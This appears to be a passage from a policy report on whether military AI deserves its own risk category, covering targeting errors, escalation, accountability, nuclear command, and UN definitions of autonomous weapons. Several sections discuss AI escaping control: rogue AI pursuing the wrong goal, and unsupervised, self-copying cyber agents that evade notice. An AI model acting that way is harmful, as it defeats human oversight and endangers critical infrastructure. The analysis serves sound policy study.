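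People can check the list and remove wrong names. At 30 seconds each, checking all 1,890 names takes about 16 hours, which two people could do in a day. At ten minutes each, it takes 315 hours, or a working week for eight people. An army that wants to use the list tomorrow has a reason to prefer the shorter check.

Even careful reviewers would miss some errors. If they accepted wrong flags as often as the West Point cadets accepted wrong advice, they would approve the flags on about 82 of the 990 civilians, or about 180 at the public's rate. The real number could be much higher, because the cadets could check each aircraft against a guide that showed the right answer, and no such guide exists for identifying combatants.

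## How do military AI risks differ from cyber, biological, disinformation and rogue-AI threats?

An army searching a city for combatants has the same problem with false alarms as a tax office searching for a few fraudsters among millions of honest taxpayers. If military AI is a different kind of risk, the difference must come from something else, such as who uses the software, what the law allows them to do with it, or how other armed forces respond.

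### The five threats compared

| Threat | Who usually acts | Is the use lawful? | Harm comes from | Who can stop it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Criminals and state hackers | A crime for private hackers, disputed for states | AI that works | Software makers, network owners, AI companies | The damage, less often the culprit |
| Biological or chemical attack | Terrorists and secret state programmes | No | AI that works | AI companies, laboratory suppliers, police | Little until people fall ill |
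| Disinformation | Governments, political groups, individuals | Often | AI that works | AI companies and social media platforms | The content, less often who is behind it |
| Rogue AI | The AI system itself | Nobody has authorised it | AI that works towards the wrong goal | Its developer or operator | Test results, if the developer publishes them |
| Military AI | Armed forces | Often, within humanitarian law | AI that works or AI that fails | The force's own officers and government | The strike, rarely the software's part in it |

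Military AI risks differ most from biological ones. A 1972 treaty bans biological weapons, so an AI company can treat a request for help making one as a sign of bad intent and refuse. An army that asks for help finding a missile battery may be acting lawfully, and better information might even spare civilians, so the company can't judge from the request alone whether to refuse.

Military AI can also cause harm either by failing, as when it mistakes a school for a barracks, or by working so well that an army attacks far more targets and a frightened rival strikes first. Better engineering reduces the first danger but may increase the second. In cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, AI does harm mainly when it works as its user intended.

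More people are in a position to stop disinformation than to stop a military use of AI, because there is no equivalent of a social media platform between an army and its target. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, calls the companies that make AI models a critical first line of defence against terrorist propaganda. When terrorists use openly available models that no company supervises, platforms can still limit the propaganda's distribution and prosecutors can charge its creators.

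Secrecy distinguishes military AI from the other threats less clearly, because state cyber operations are just as hard for outsiders to examine. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, discuss NotPetya, Russian malware that did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries in 2017. American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers, but there is still no public record of who authorised the malware to spread beyond Ukraine. Outsiders know similarly little about Maven's part in the Minab strike.

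### Seven dimensions of risk

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) allows a more systematic comparison. It characterizes six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions. The first three are whether the harm is intentional, whether it comes from a model's competence or its failure, and whether people, AI or both cause it (the "entity"). The other four are polarity (whether one agent is involved or several interact), linearity (whether events follow a straight chain or form feedback loops), reach (whether the harm spills over to third parties) and order (whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of one).

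Chin has no separate entry for military AI. Lethal autonomous weapons appear in two lines under cyber offence, as a similar risk in which people or AI systems could misuse the weapons to cause mass casualties. That description fits a deliberate massacre by drones, but not two of the military cases that people worry about most, a mistaken strike and a clash between two countries' automated defences. In the table below, the ratings for cyber offence and gradual loss of control are Chin's, and the other two columns apply the same scale to these two cases.

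| Dimension | Cyber offence | Gradual loss of control | Mistaken strike | Clash of automated defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional | Unintentional | Unintentional | Unintentional |
| Competency | Competent | Competent | Incompetent | Either |
| Entity | Variable | Variable | People and AI | People and AI |
| Polarity | Single-agent | Multi-agent | Single-agent | Multi-agent |
| Linearity | Linear | Non-linear | Linear | Non-linear |
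| Reach | Internalised | Internalised | Externalised | Externalised |
| Order | First | First | First | First |

The mistaken strike matches none of Chin's six risks, because Chin rates none of them as a failure of competence. This is partly because Chin chose catastrophic risks, such as those that could kill several million people, and one wrong target is far below that. The clash of automated defences closely resembles gradual loss of control. An arms race in military AI would fit Chin's geopolitical risk, whose harm is unintentional, non-linear and second-order, because the competition causes it rather than any particular system.

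The scheme therefore gives some support to both sides. Military AI does not fit under cyber offence, but most of its catastrophic forms closely resemble another entry on Chin's list. Chin acknowledges that the ratings are debatable. For example, Chin rates the reach of CBRN attacks as internalised, although a pandemic would spread far beyond the people involved in starting it. Disinformation is not among the six entries.

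### When the user is also the regulator

A standard misuse test measures the uplift, or extra ability, that a model gives a malicious outsider. The test is useful because an authority over the user wants to deny them that ability. In the military case, the government that has authority over the army buys the model to give the army that ability.

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that the focus on CBRN weapons has distracted from how armed forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and targeting. Their main example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, which required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Almost no model had reached that threshold in 2024, so the rule did not cover the models that armed forces were then adopting. They also consider personal data in commercial models a proliferation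 risk, because an army can use records that inform advertising to find a person. Tests for dangerous biological knowledge would not detect this risk.

Malik and colleagues note that the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, like the AI Act, make companies answerable for their systems but do not cover the state as a military user. They also examined six oversight bodies in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia. At most one could lawfully be notified of a specific operation while it was under way, because the laws that give these bodies access to secrets often exclude information about current operations. No legislature is publicly known to have reviewed a decision to authorise an autonomous cyber weapon before the weapon was used.

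Governments regulate the prisons, police forces and tax offices they run, and armed forces also have internal rules, including Directive 3000.09 and the legal reviews that Article 36 requires. But a prisoner can usually complain to a court and a taxpayer can appeal, while people in another country who are on a secret target list can do neither, and their own government is an enemy of the one targeting them.

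### How military AI could cause or widen a war

Some language models escalated readily in wargames, but military AI could make war more likely even if every model were cautious.

**Faster decisions.** According to Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*, the time from choosing a target to firing has fallen from about a day for cruise missiles in the 1990s to as little as five seconds for some autonomous systems. Comparing such different weapons exaggerates the change, but the time has clearly fallen. Suppose one country can find and destroy its neighbour's radars within minutes. The neighbour's leaders know they could lose the radars while waiting for a second report, so they approve responses in advance or leave them to software. Fewer people can then catch a false alarm before it triggers a response.

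In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Fujimoto and Benz recount how the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted it and declared a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. Petrov had only minutes to decide, and an automated response might have left him no time to intervene.

Speed can also help. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) points out that autonomous systems could give leaders more time and make military communications more resilient.

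If software produces a reliable picture of the situation in two minutes instead of twenty, a leader gains eighteen minutes to think. But leaders might not use the time that way, because staff under pressure may spend it on more targets.

**Interacting systems.** *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) gives the example of automated border systems that accidentally start firing on one another. One country's system might misclassify a stray drone as an attack and shoot at it. The other country's system detects the gunfire and shoots back, as its rules require. The first system then detects a real attack. This could happen even if each maker had tested its own product thoroughly, because nobody would have tested the two together.

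*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls a rapid spiral of this kind a "flash war", after the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms helped erase almost $1 trillion from the value of American shares in under half an hour. Share prices recovered quickly, but deaths in a flash war would be permanent. Unlike trading programs, which can keep trading, drones run out of fuel and ammunition, so a clash between border guns might end before it became a war. Nobody has documented a flash war, and the analogy cannot show how likely one is.

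The aftermath of an accident could be dangerous too. Governments usually calm a crisis by explaining what went wrong. Fujimoto and Benz cite a warning that this is much harder when the accident involves AI, because a government may be unable to explain the system's behaviour or promise to prevent a repeat.

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that leaders will find it politically easier to start wars when machines replace their soldiers. Total deaths could then rise even if each war kills fewer people. For example, if autonomous weapons cut the deaths per war from 1,000 to 400 but a country fights six wars in a decade instead of two, total deaths rise from 2,000 to 2,400. War crimes would also be easier to hide because fewer soldiers would be there to witness them. Cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones already let governments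 attack without risking their troops, so AI would strengthen an existing incentive.

**Arms racing.** Governments keep their military AI secret, and Garcia argues that this leads rivals to assume the worst. A government that fears falling behind shortens its tests and fields a system early. Its rival sees the deployment but not the shortened tests, and hurries too. Both end up with less reliable weapons than either wanted. AI companies also race one another, but a company that releases a faulty chatbot does not usually give its competitor a reason to attack.

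The evidence for all four mechanisms is mostly reasoning and analogy. But they point to a danger that arises between armed forces, which a test of one model or weapon could easily miss.

### When no person chose the target

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. A manufacturer is normally responsible for a defective product, but a machine that learns can act in ways its manufacturer could not foresee. Society then has to either ban the machine or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what it does. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) traces how Robert Sparrow extended the argument to lethal autonomous weapons and how later writers divided the gap into several types.

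Suppose a commander activates an autonomous weapon over a road that enemy tanks use, and two hours later it destroys an ambulance. The programmer did not choose the ambulance as a target, the commander did not know it would come, and nobody can punish the weapon. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the commander is still to blame, because they chose to activate a weapon that could foreseeably make mistakes.

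This is a good answer about moral blame, but a criminal conviction requires more. Malik and colleagues cite the case of Tihomir Blaškić, in which appeal judges at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held that a commander could not be convicted merely for knowing of some risk, however low. The commander needed to have information that gave notice of the crimes. The International Criminal Court's statute is broader, and military commanders can be liable under it if they "should have known". Even so, a commander may have no warning before a weapon that acts within seconds does harm.

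The state's responsibility is simpler because international law attributes the conduct of armed forces to their state, whether a soldier or a machine carried out the attack. The ambulance crew's government could demand compensation even if no officer went to prison. But compensation paid by the state may deter a reckless commander less than the prospect of a trial.

Two Russian drones show why it matters what people decide beforehand. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) describes a July 2026 strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia that killed three civilians. Operators selected the petrol station and software chose only the exact point of impact, so there is no serious gap here. The V2U is a harder case because examples that Ukraine recovered in late 2025 no longer had the communications equipment that would suggest an operator's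 control. The software would therefore have made any choice of target after launch.

The responsibility gap isn't unique to war either. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) finds the same problem in civilian AI agents, which no user, developer or deployer fully controls. And with decision-support systems, which armed forces use far more widely than fully autonomous weapons, an officer still formally approves the strike. The gap is therefore a weak reason to give military AI its own category, though it is a real problem.

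### A setting rather than a hazard?

Critics of a separate category can argue that military AI poses familiar hazards in a setting where they do more damage. Fujimoto and Benz expect military systems to have the same weaknesses as any other AI system, and poisoned data, flattery of the user and false alarms also cause problems in banks and hospitals. On this view, specialists in those hazards should deal with them in the armed forces as well.

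Founders Pledge wants more work on military AI, but its description of autonomous weapons as a "threat multiplier" fits this objection, because it means the weapons make recognized dangers such as great-power war and nuclear war more likely. Vision of Humanity likewise concludes that AI is making existing violence more efficient rather than creating new categories of it.

Supporters of a separate category have a strong reply to the objection that military AI has no technical failure of its own. The same objection would rule out biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, because the accepted categories aren't based on technical faults either. A model that helps someone make a nerve agent is working correctly, and it is a CBRN risk because of the harm that follows.

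The broad headings also leave gaps. Stelling and colleagues quote the framework of NAVER, a South Korean technology company, which divides AI harms into loss of control and misuse. Its description of misuse covers biochemical weapons and using systems "against their original purpose". That description does not cover an army that uses a targeting system as intended but hits the wrong building.

This reply doesn't apply to every military use of AI. Armed forces also use AI to order spare parts and schedule dental appointments, and military use alone doesn't make those applications especially dangerous. The argument that military AI risks are different has to rest on the use of force and rivalry between states. Three disputed cases show how far that argument extends.

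### Military cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, warn about AI agents that would plan and carry out cyber operations for a state without supervision. They argue that two groups of specialists have overlooked this danger. Researchers who study loss of control tend to imagine a future superintelligence and say little about how it would do damage. Military ethicists concentrate on physical weapons, which depend on fuel, ammunition and maintenance. Those needs make a single rogue drone more like an industrial accident than a global catastrophe, but they don't limit software that can copy itself.

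Dubber and Lazar argue that states have two reasons to build such agents. Threatening a rival's electricity, water or fuel is a powerful form of coercion. An agent could also act as a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates after an enemy has destroyed the government or cut off its communications. Both motives encourage states to deploy agents before they finish testing them.

Dubber and Lazar answer three objections:

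- Autonomous agents may be too fragile to work without people. They reply that computer networks follow clear rules and are easier for software to interpret than a battlefield. Two simple worms with no ability to adapt, WannaCry and NotPetya, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017.
- A large model might be too conspicuous to spread unnoticed. They point out that organisations have repeatedly failed to notice the theft of hundreds of gigabytes of data.
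- States could agree on a ban. Verifying it would be hard, because a state that reveals a software flaw it has found lets its rivals repair it. Code also leaks far more easily than nuclear material.

In 2025 they had no public evidence that any state had deployed a complete agent, and they considered reliable autonomous planning the main missing part. Planning is probably less of an obstacle now, given how much OpenAI's assessment of Astra's cyber capabilities had changed by 2026.

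This case mostly favours the sceptics. It combines two established threats, cyberattacks and loss of control, and Dubber and Lazar admit that many of their defences, such as dividing networks into segments and keeping manual backups, are long-standing cybersecurity advice. Existing cyber tests would also measure much of the agent's relevant skill. They would not show whether a government intended to aim the agent at a water supply or had deployed it too early. Cyber and loss-of-control specialists could study the agent together, but somebody would still have to examine the state's decision to use it.

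### AI in nuclear command

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) covers AI in the systems that governments use to command nuclear weapons. It warns that AI could leave less time to respond or produce misleading information, and demands that people keep control. In committee, 118 states voted for the draft, nine voted against it and 44 abstained. According to the UN record, the nine included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the draft or abstained.

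The United States and China jointly affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France have similar policies. Yet none of these governments voted for the General Assembly's demand. This is the clearest example of a problem with regulating military AI, which is that the governments that would make the rules also use the technology.

Nuclear war could also start in other ways even if humans control the launch decision. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes "left of launch" operations, in which armed forces try to predict an enemy launch and disable the weapons first. AI could help find the launchers, and an enemy afraid of losing its missiles might fire early even if a human approved every step of the operation. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of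 AI* that, for now, the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

Some governments may even want a system that nobody can stop. Fakti.bg's *Изкуственият интелект може да направи ядрените заплахи по-убедителни*, a Bulgarian news report, summarises an experiment by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz with more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public. In the scenario, Russia attacks Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. Some participants read that people controlled the decision to strike, while others read that Russia had handed it to an automated system. The automated threat made the public over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and the politicians about 9% more likely to support backing down. Many participants did not change their position,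 but the result suggests a leader could gain from giving up control, or from pretending to have done so.

Specialists in loss of control treat a system that people cannot interrupt as a failure. But a government could build such a system for nuclear coercion precisely because people cannot interrupt it. No company test for rogue behaviour would address this risk, because the system would be doing what its government wanted.

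Sceptics can reply that the idea is older than modern AI. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built "Dead Hand", a system that could pass launch authority to a junior officer if the leadership died. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former White House official Pranay Vaddi recalls nuclear specialists asking why they should discuss AI when they had so many other problems. The subject also overlaps with disinformation. Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?* reports Erin Dumbacher's warning that a fake video could convince a leader that an attack was imminent. The danger of an automated threat is different in kind from those that AI companies test for, but nuclear policy already has its own experts and institutions, and they may need colleagues who understand AI more than a separate risk category.

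### Autonomous drones and armed groups

Insurgents and terrorists are much closer to the malicious outsider in a standard misuse test. Vision of Humanity counts 565 armed groups that carried out at least one drone attack between 2018 and 2025, though that figure includes national armed forces as well as rebels and criminals. Most of these attacks needed no autonomy. Lawfare reports that when Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) first used armed drones against Nigerian military sites, in December 2024, it sent four carrying improvised grenades.

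Some armed groups already use AI for advice. Former fighters from Boko Haram and its offshoot ISWAP told researchers they had been asking AI systems about weapons and planning since 2023. One recalled learning to send smaller, better-coordinated units after forces of 200 had suffered heavy losses. A company could measure this kind of uplift much as it measures help with a pathogen, though few would want to publish the details.

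There is more disagreement about autonomous drones. Paterson and Khalil (2026) observe in *The ungoverned sky* that assisted navigation reduces the skill an operator needs, but that developing autonomous navigation still takes advanced programming, testing facilities and specialist knowledge. Fishman expects terrorists to attack with autonomous drones within a few years, because they accept errors that most armies would not and can therefore manage with simple, freely available models. Fishman discloses a commercial interest as co-founder of a company that sells safety services to AI developers. The two views are compatible if terrorists adapt finished software rather than write their own. The timing of attacks may then depend on how soon others make that software easy to use.

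*AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) finds a strong case for classing swarms of armed, fully autonomous drones as weapons of mass destruction. If that is right, terrorist swarms would belong in the same category as chemical and biological weapons, and companies could adapt their existing tests. The argument about a state regulating itself does not apply here, because governments want to stop terrorists and can try to do so with police, export controls and anti-drone defences.

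### Which arguments survive

There is no good case that military AI fails in technically unique ways, and the responsibility gap does little to justify a separate category because it is so common in civilian life. The objection that military use is a setting rather than a hazard is a good reason to reject a category that covers everything an armed force does with AI. But it doesn't work as a general rule, because it would also rule out most of the categories that its supporters accept.

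Two differences hold up better. A state can be both the lawful user of a dangerous system and the only authority able to restrain it, and two systems that each work as designed can still push their owners towards war. These differences separate the use of force by rival states from misuse by outsiders, so an army's drone and a terrorist's drone fall into different categories even when both run the same software. They separate military AI from cyber less neatly than the usual lists suggest, because state cyber operations share both features.

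## Where would the boundary of the category run?

A category based on states' use of force still needs a boundary, and governments have argued for more than a decade about where to draw one for autonomous weapons. The three most important definitions are the Pentagon's, the ICRC's and the one the UN expert group agreed on in September 2026. Weapons that search for their own targets have a similar status under all three, but much of the military AI used in recent wars is harder to classify.

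### Three definitions

Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. The full definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes operator-supervised systems, which a person can override but which need no further input to attack. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The revision dropped the word "human" before "operator", but this changed little about who may supervise a weapon because, as Human Rights Watch (2023) points out, the directive defines an operator as a person.

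The ICRC also defines autonomous weapons as those that "select" and "engage" targets without human intervention. Its definition covers landmines as a rudimentary case, but the Pentagon's directive excludes them.

The UN group's text adds a third verb, "identify". Its June 2026 draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons combined with "functionally integrated technological components" that together can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by the person operating the system. The 128 states party to the CCW agreed on the final elements on 4 September, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). The group calls its wording a working characterisation, which leaves states free to change it later or exempt some types of weapon.

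The US distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons depends partly on how people intend to use them, while the UN text's definition depends on what a system can do. Suppose a missile could pick a tank out of a group by itself, but pilots are supposed to fire it only at a tank they have already chosen. The Pentagon would call it semi-autonomous. It has the capability the UN text describes, but a separate clause excludes it when the people carrying out the attack determine the specific target, so the UN definition could cover the same missile in some attacks but not others.

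### Does the weapon have to be lethal?

The word "lethal" is part of the UN group's mandate, but humanitarian law does not define lethality. The opening transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the United States asking for a definition limited to systems that engage a target "with lethal force". South Korea proposed similar wording, arguing that "lethal" should keep its plain meaning. On a strict reading, such a definition would exclude a weapon that only injures people, or a drone built to destroy electrical equipment.

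In the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's meeting, Panama objected that a text limited to killing would reinterpret existing humanitarian law, which protects civilians from injury as well as death and also protects their property. France did not want any definition of lethality, and Ireland said that adding "lethal force" to the main sentence would upset a compromise the group had already reached.

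That compromise appears in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which keeps the word "lethal" but adds that a system still counts if people can use it without loss of life, for example to injure someone or destroy an object. New Zealand suggested that any mention of lethality in the main sentence would have to refer to what the weapon can do. According to the United Nations record, the chair similarly explained on 4 September that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows, including the manner of engagement. On this reading, a weapon that could kill is covered even when it destroys an empty lorry, but one that could never kill anybody might not be.

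The American position in Geneva is narrower than American policy at home. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* covers lethal and non-lethal, kinetic and non-kinetic force, so it can apply to a weapon that jams a radar. The United States may be more cautious in Geneva because it can rewrite its own directive at will but would need its rivals' consent to change an agreed UN text.

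### What do "identify" and "select" mean?

When "and" joins the verbs in a definition, each verb is another test a weapon must meet, so adding "identify" can only shrink the class or leave it unchanged. The choice of verbs was one of the most debated issues of the September 2025 session, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* from Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors the talks.

Many delegations preferred a definition with two verbs because adding a third, "identify", might create loopholes. The chair had argued that "select" already includes identification. Other delegations replied that identification and selection are distinct phases of targeting, a view Sri Lanka repeated in March 2026. Some also feared that the shorter wording would blur the boundary with weapons outside the talks. Italy wants the definition to require autonomy in all three functions. South Africa proposed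 "positively identify" to add certainty and help with accountability. But under that wording, a crude weapon that can't reliably tell a tank from a tractor might have fallen outside the definition because it identifies targets so poorly.

How much "identify" narrows the class depends on its meaning. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds at least five senses in the group's records:

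- detecting that something is there
- confirming that an object is the particular target a person chose
- matching an object to a stored target profile
- creating that profile before launch
- deciding whether the object is a lawful target

Almost any weapon with a sensor can do the first, but none does the fourth, because people write the profile. If "identify" meant the fourth, the class would be empty. The UN text avoids this by counting a weapon even when a person has set the characteristics of its targets. Sari finds that profile matching is now the dominant meaning of "identify".

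"Select" is ambiguous too, because armed forces select targets in stages. In NATO's process for planned attacks, governments first approve broad sets of targets. Staff then list individual candidates, check that each is lawful and rank them. Finally, the crew confirms that the object in front of it is the approved target. An autonomous weapon usually performs only the last part of this process. Sari concludes that a definition should focus more on how people and the weapon divide the work than on how the definition joins its verbs.

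This division also affects the law. The ICRC suggests that users must complete their duty to verify a target before they activate the weapon. Sari argues that they can't fully do so, because the duty concerns the actual object under attack, and nobody knows which object that will be until the weapon finds it.

### When has a person chosen the target?

The clause that excludes weapons whose users determine "the specific target" also excludes those whose users determine a "specific group of targets". The chair's example of such a group was a particular formation that the attackers have identified. A weapon used against a class of targets, such as all enemy tanks in a valley, is not excluded, because the weapon then determines which tanks to attack.

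Turkey insisted on keeping this exclusion in full, and Italy said it rightly limits the text to cases in which people do not define the target. Ireland, Brazil and Pakistan saw a loophole. For example, an officer might identify a column of eight military lorries and launch a weapon that takes 40 minutes to reach it. If two lorries leave and a bus joins in that time, the officer has still determined a specific group, but that decision is out of date. Ireland warned that the operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. It supported a Brazilian proposal to tie the exclusion to the circumstances at the time of the attack.

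Bangladesh, Panama, Colombia and the ICRC preferred "group of specific targets", which would require a person to choose every target in the group. Under the chair's word order, an officer could arguably choose a column of vehicles without looking at each one.

The Pentagon's phrase "specific target groups" raises the same problem. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article for the legal website Just Security, Tan (2026) argues that the department should update its definitions rather than replace them. Tan is concerned that the Pentagon is pushing AI into weapons while nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

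There are good reasons to keep the existing structure. It classifies weapons by what the operator does, so it applies equally to a gun from 1980 and a drone with a neural network. It also resembles the UN text's exclusion clause, which would make it easier for the United States to apply the two together.

An update to the directive could do the most good by clarifying what counts as selecting a group of targets. Suppose software marks 30 vehicles on a screen and an operator approves them all with one click before launching 30 drones. The drones are arguably semi-autonomous because an operator selected the group, even if they didn't look closely at any of the vehicles. A better definition could require the operator to have recently examined each target. The software that marked the vehicles would still fall outside the directive, which covers only weapon systems. Including that software would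 require the wider scope that Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend.

### Why decision support falls outside

Decision-support systems fall outside all three definitions because they are not weapons, and at least one human decision separates their output from an attack. The UN group's August 2024 text came close to including them by covering systems that can identify, select and engage a target "or support the accomplishment of these tasks", but the November version dropped those words.

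The best argument for including decision-support systems is that they do most of the automated target selection. Sari finds AI and other software in use at every stage of the targeting process, though no existing system automates all of it. Israel's Gospel system, for example, reportedly checks whether a suspect's telephone is at a particular address before it alerts an analyst. A weapon in flight has far less computing power and intelligence data. A definition based on the weapon's final choice of target would therefore omit the software that had already narrowed the options.

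Many rules for autonomous weapons don't fit software that gives advice, such as a ranked list of targets. The December 2025 UN text, for example, recommends limits on how long a weapon operates and over what area, and refers to self-destruct mechanisms. Other measures in the text, including steps against automation bias and interfaces that people can understand, suit decision-support software at least as well as weapons. One risk category could therefore cover both technologies, but it would need separate definitions and tests for each.

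The boundary between decision-support software and autonomous weapons is also easy to cross. If headquarters software chooses targets and sends them to drones that attack without anyone's approval, the software and the drones together could form one autonomous weapon. France reads the UN text as covering components in different places. The United States disliked the phrase "functionally integrated" and proposed "whose integrated functions enable the system" to attack, which would make clear that the system as a whole must perform the three functions. Under either wording, an army could make its decision-support software part of an autonomous weapon by removing a single approval step, without changing how the software ranks targets.

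### Six systems

The table applies the three definitions to a typical version of each system.

| System | Autonomous weapon under the US directive? | Under the ICRC's definition? | Under the UN text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's automatic missile defence | Yes, operator-supervised | Yes | Yes, unless states exempt it later |
| Loitering munition that searches for radars | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drone that guides itself at the end of its flight | No, semi-autonomous | No | No |
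| System that ranks targets | No | No | No |
| Language model that drafts operational plans | No | No | No |
| Military cyber agent | No, expressly excluded | Unclear | Unclear |

The American Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles, entered service in 1980, and more than 20 other countries have adopted it. It searches for incoming missiles, assesses the threat, fires and checks the result without operator input during the engagement. It therefore meets all three definitions, though few people who worry about military AI have such an old defensive weapon in mind. Britain took a much narrower view in 2018, suggesting that Phalanx can detect a target but cannot select one through its own reasoning. A definition that required such reasoning would cover very few existing weapons.

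Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition, flies to an area its users have chosen, looks for radar signals, compares them with a library of hostile ones and attacks a match without further human approval. Other loitering munitions send video to an operator who picks the target, and these are not autonomous weapons under any of the definitions. A category therefore can't include or exclude loitering munitions as a group.

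**Self-guiding drone.** The pilot chooses a vehicle before jamming cuts the link. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the original version of the directive, required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that a weapon that loses contact attacks only targets an operator has already selected. But if smoke hides the vehicle and the drone locks on to a similar one nearby when the smoke clears, the drone has chosen the new target itself. If engineers let the drone accept any vehicle of that type within a search area, it works much like a Harpy.

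A risk category that copied any of the three definitions would exclude Maven, a target-ranking system. It would therefore also exclude the part software may have played in selecting the school in Minab.

A language model that drafts military plans is harder to place, even in a wide category. One draft may contain a timetable for fuel deliveries, repairs to a bridge and a list of targets for the first night. Only the target list directly concerns an attack, but the same model wrote all three.

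**Cyber agent.** An agent that finds and attacks computer networks by itself may act with less human involvement than any drone. The Pentagon's directive excludes cyber capabilities, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* also notes. Sari's account of autonomous weapons would exclude most such agents too, because it requires kinetic force. However, Australia's guidance on legal reviews defines weapons to include "intangible" devices that damage or neutralise objects. By that standard, an agent designed to wreck a power station's turbines could be a weapon, but one designed to steal documents would not be.

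### Narrow or wide?

A narrow boundary, such as the UN group's, has the advantage that 128 states have already accepted it. But it would leave out four of the six systems, or three if cyber agents count. Those left out include the self-guiding drones in Ukraine and the targeting software in Gaza and Iran, which are already shaping attacks. The boundary would include Phalanx, which has been in service for more than 45 years.

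If the category covered everything an armed force does with AI, it would include all six, but the people running it might spend so much time on spare parts and payroll that they had little left for targeting.

A broad definition does less harm if it does not impose the same rules on everything it covers. France supports a broad characterisation partly because the characterisation does not itself prohibit or restrict anything. The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and to allow the rest to target only objects that are military by nature. A ship's gun that fires only at missiles would satisfy both rules, so including it in the definition would restrict its users little. But a risk category also requires people to carry out tests, and each system added to it takes some of their time.

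A reasonable compromise would include any system that selects or recommends a target, or recommends a way to attack one. This would cover the ranking software, the target list in a language model's plan and a cyber agent built to cause damage, but not systems that manage spare parts or payroll. It would also cover the self-guiding drone if the drone could switch to another vehicle. Some logistics software would remain hard to classify, because software that decides which artillery unit gets the last shells also influences what that unit can attack. Old air defences would stay inside the boundary, but decades of records could make new tests unnecessary until someone changed the software or mounted the same gun on a vehicle in a city.

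## What have states agreed internationally?

The United Nations already treats autonomous weapons as a separate subject, with an expert group, regular General Assembly resolutions and, since September 2026, an agreed description. Governments have discussed these weapons for 13 years without adopting a binding rule. They have now agreed on the elements of an "instrument", which could be a treaty or voluntary guidance, and have given themselves until 2028 to write it.

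### How the talks reached a text

States adopted the CCW in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its separate protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The main dispute described in Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) is over a protocol on autonomous weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so one government can block such a protocol.

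The subject reached the CCW in 2013. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three informal meetings of experts, one a year from 2014 to 2016, before states set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Its task has since grown in small steps:

| Year of decision | What states asked the experts to do |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures" in ten days of meetings |
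| 2023 | Agree on "elements of an instrument" by 2026, whatever its legal status |
| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding |

By the time of the 2021 decision, 40 countries had called for new international law. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) names Russia, the United States, India and Israel as the governments mainly responsible for blocking negotiations. The United States proposed two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct instead, but few other countries supported it.

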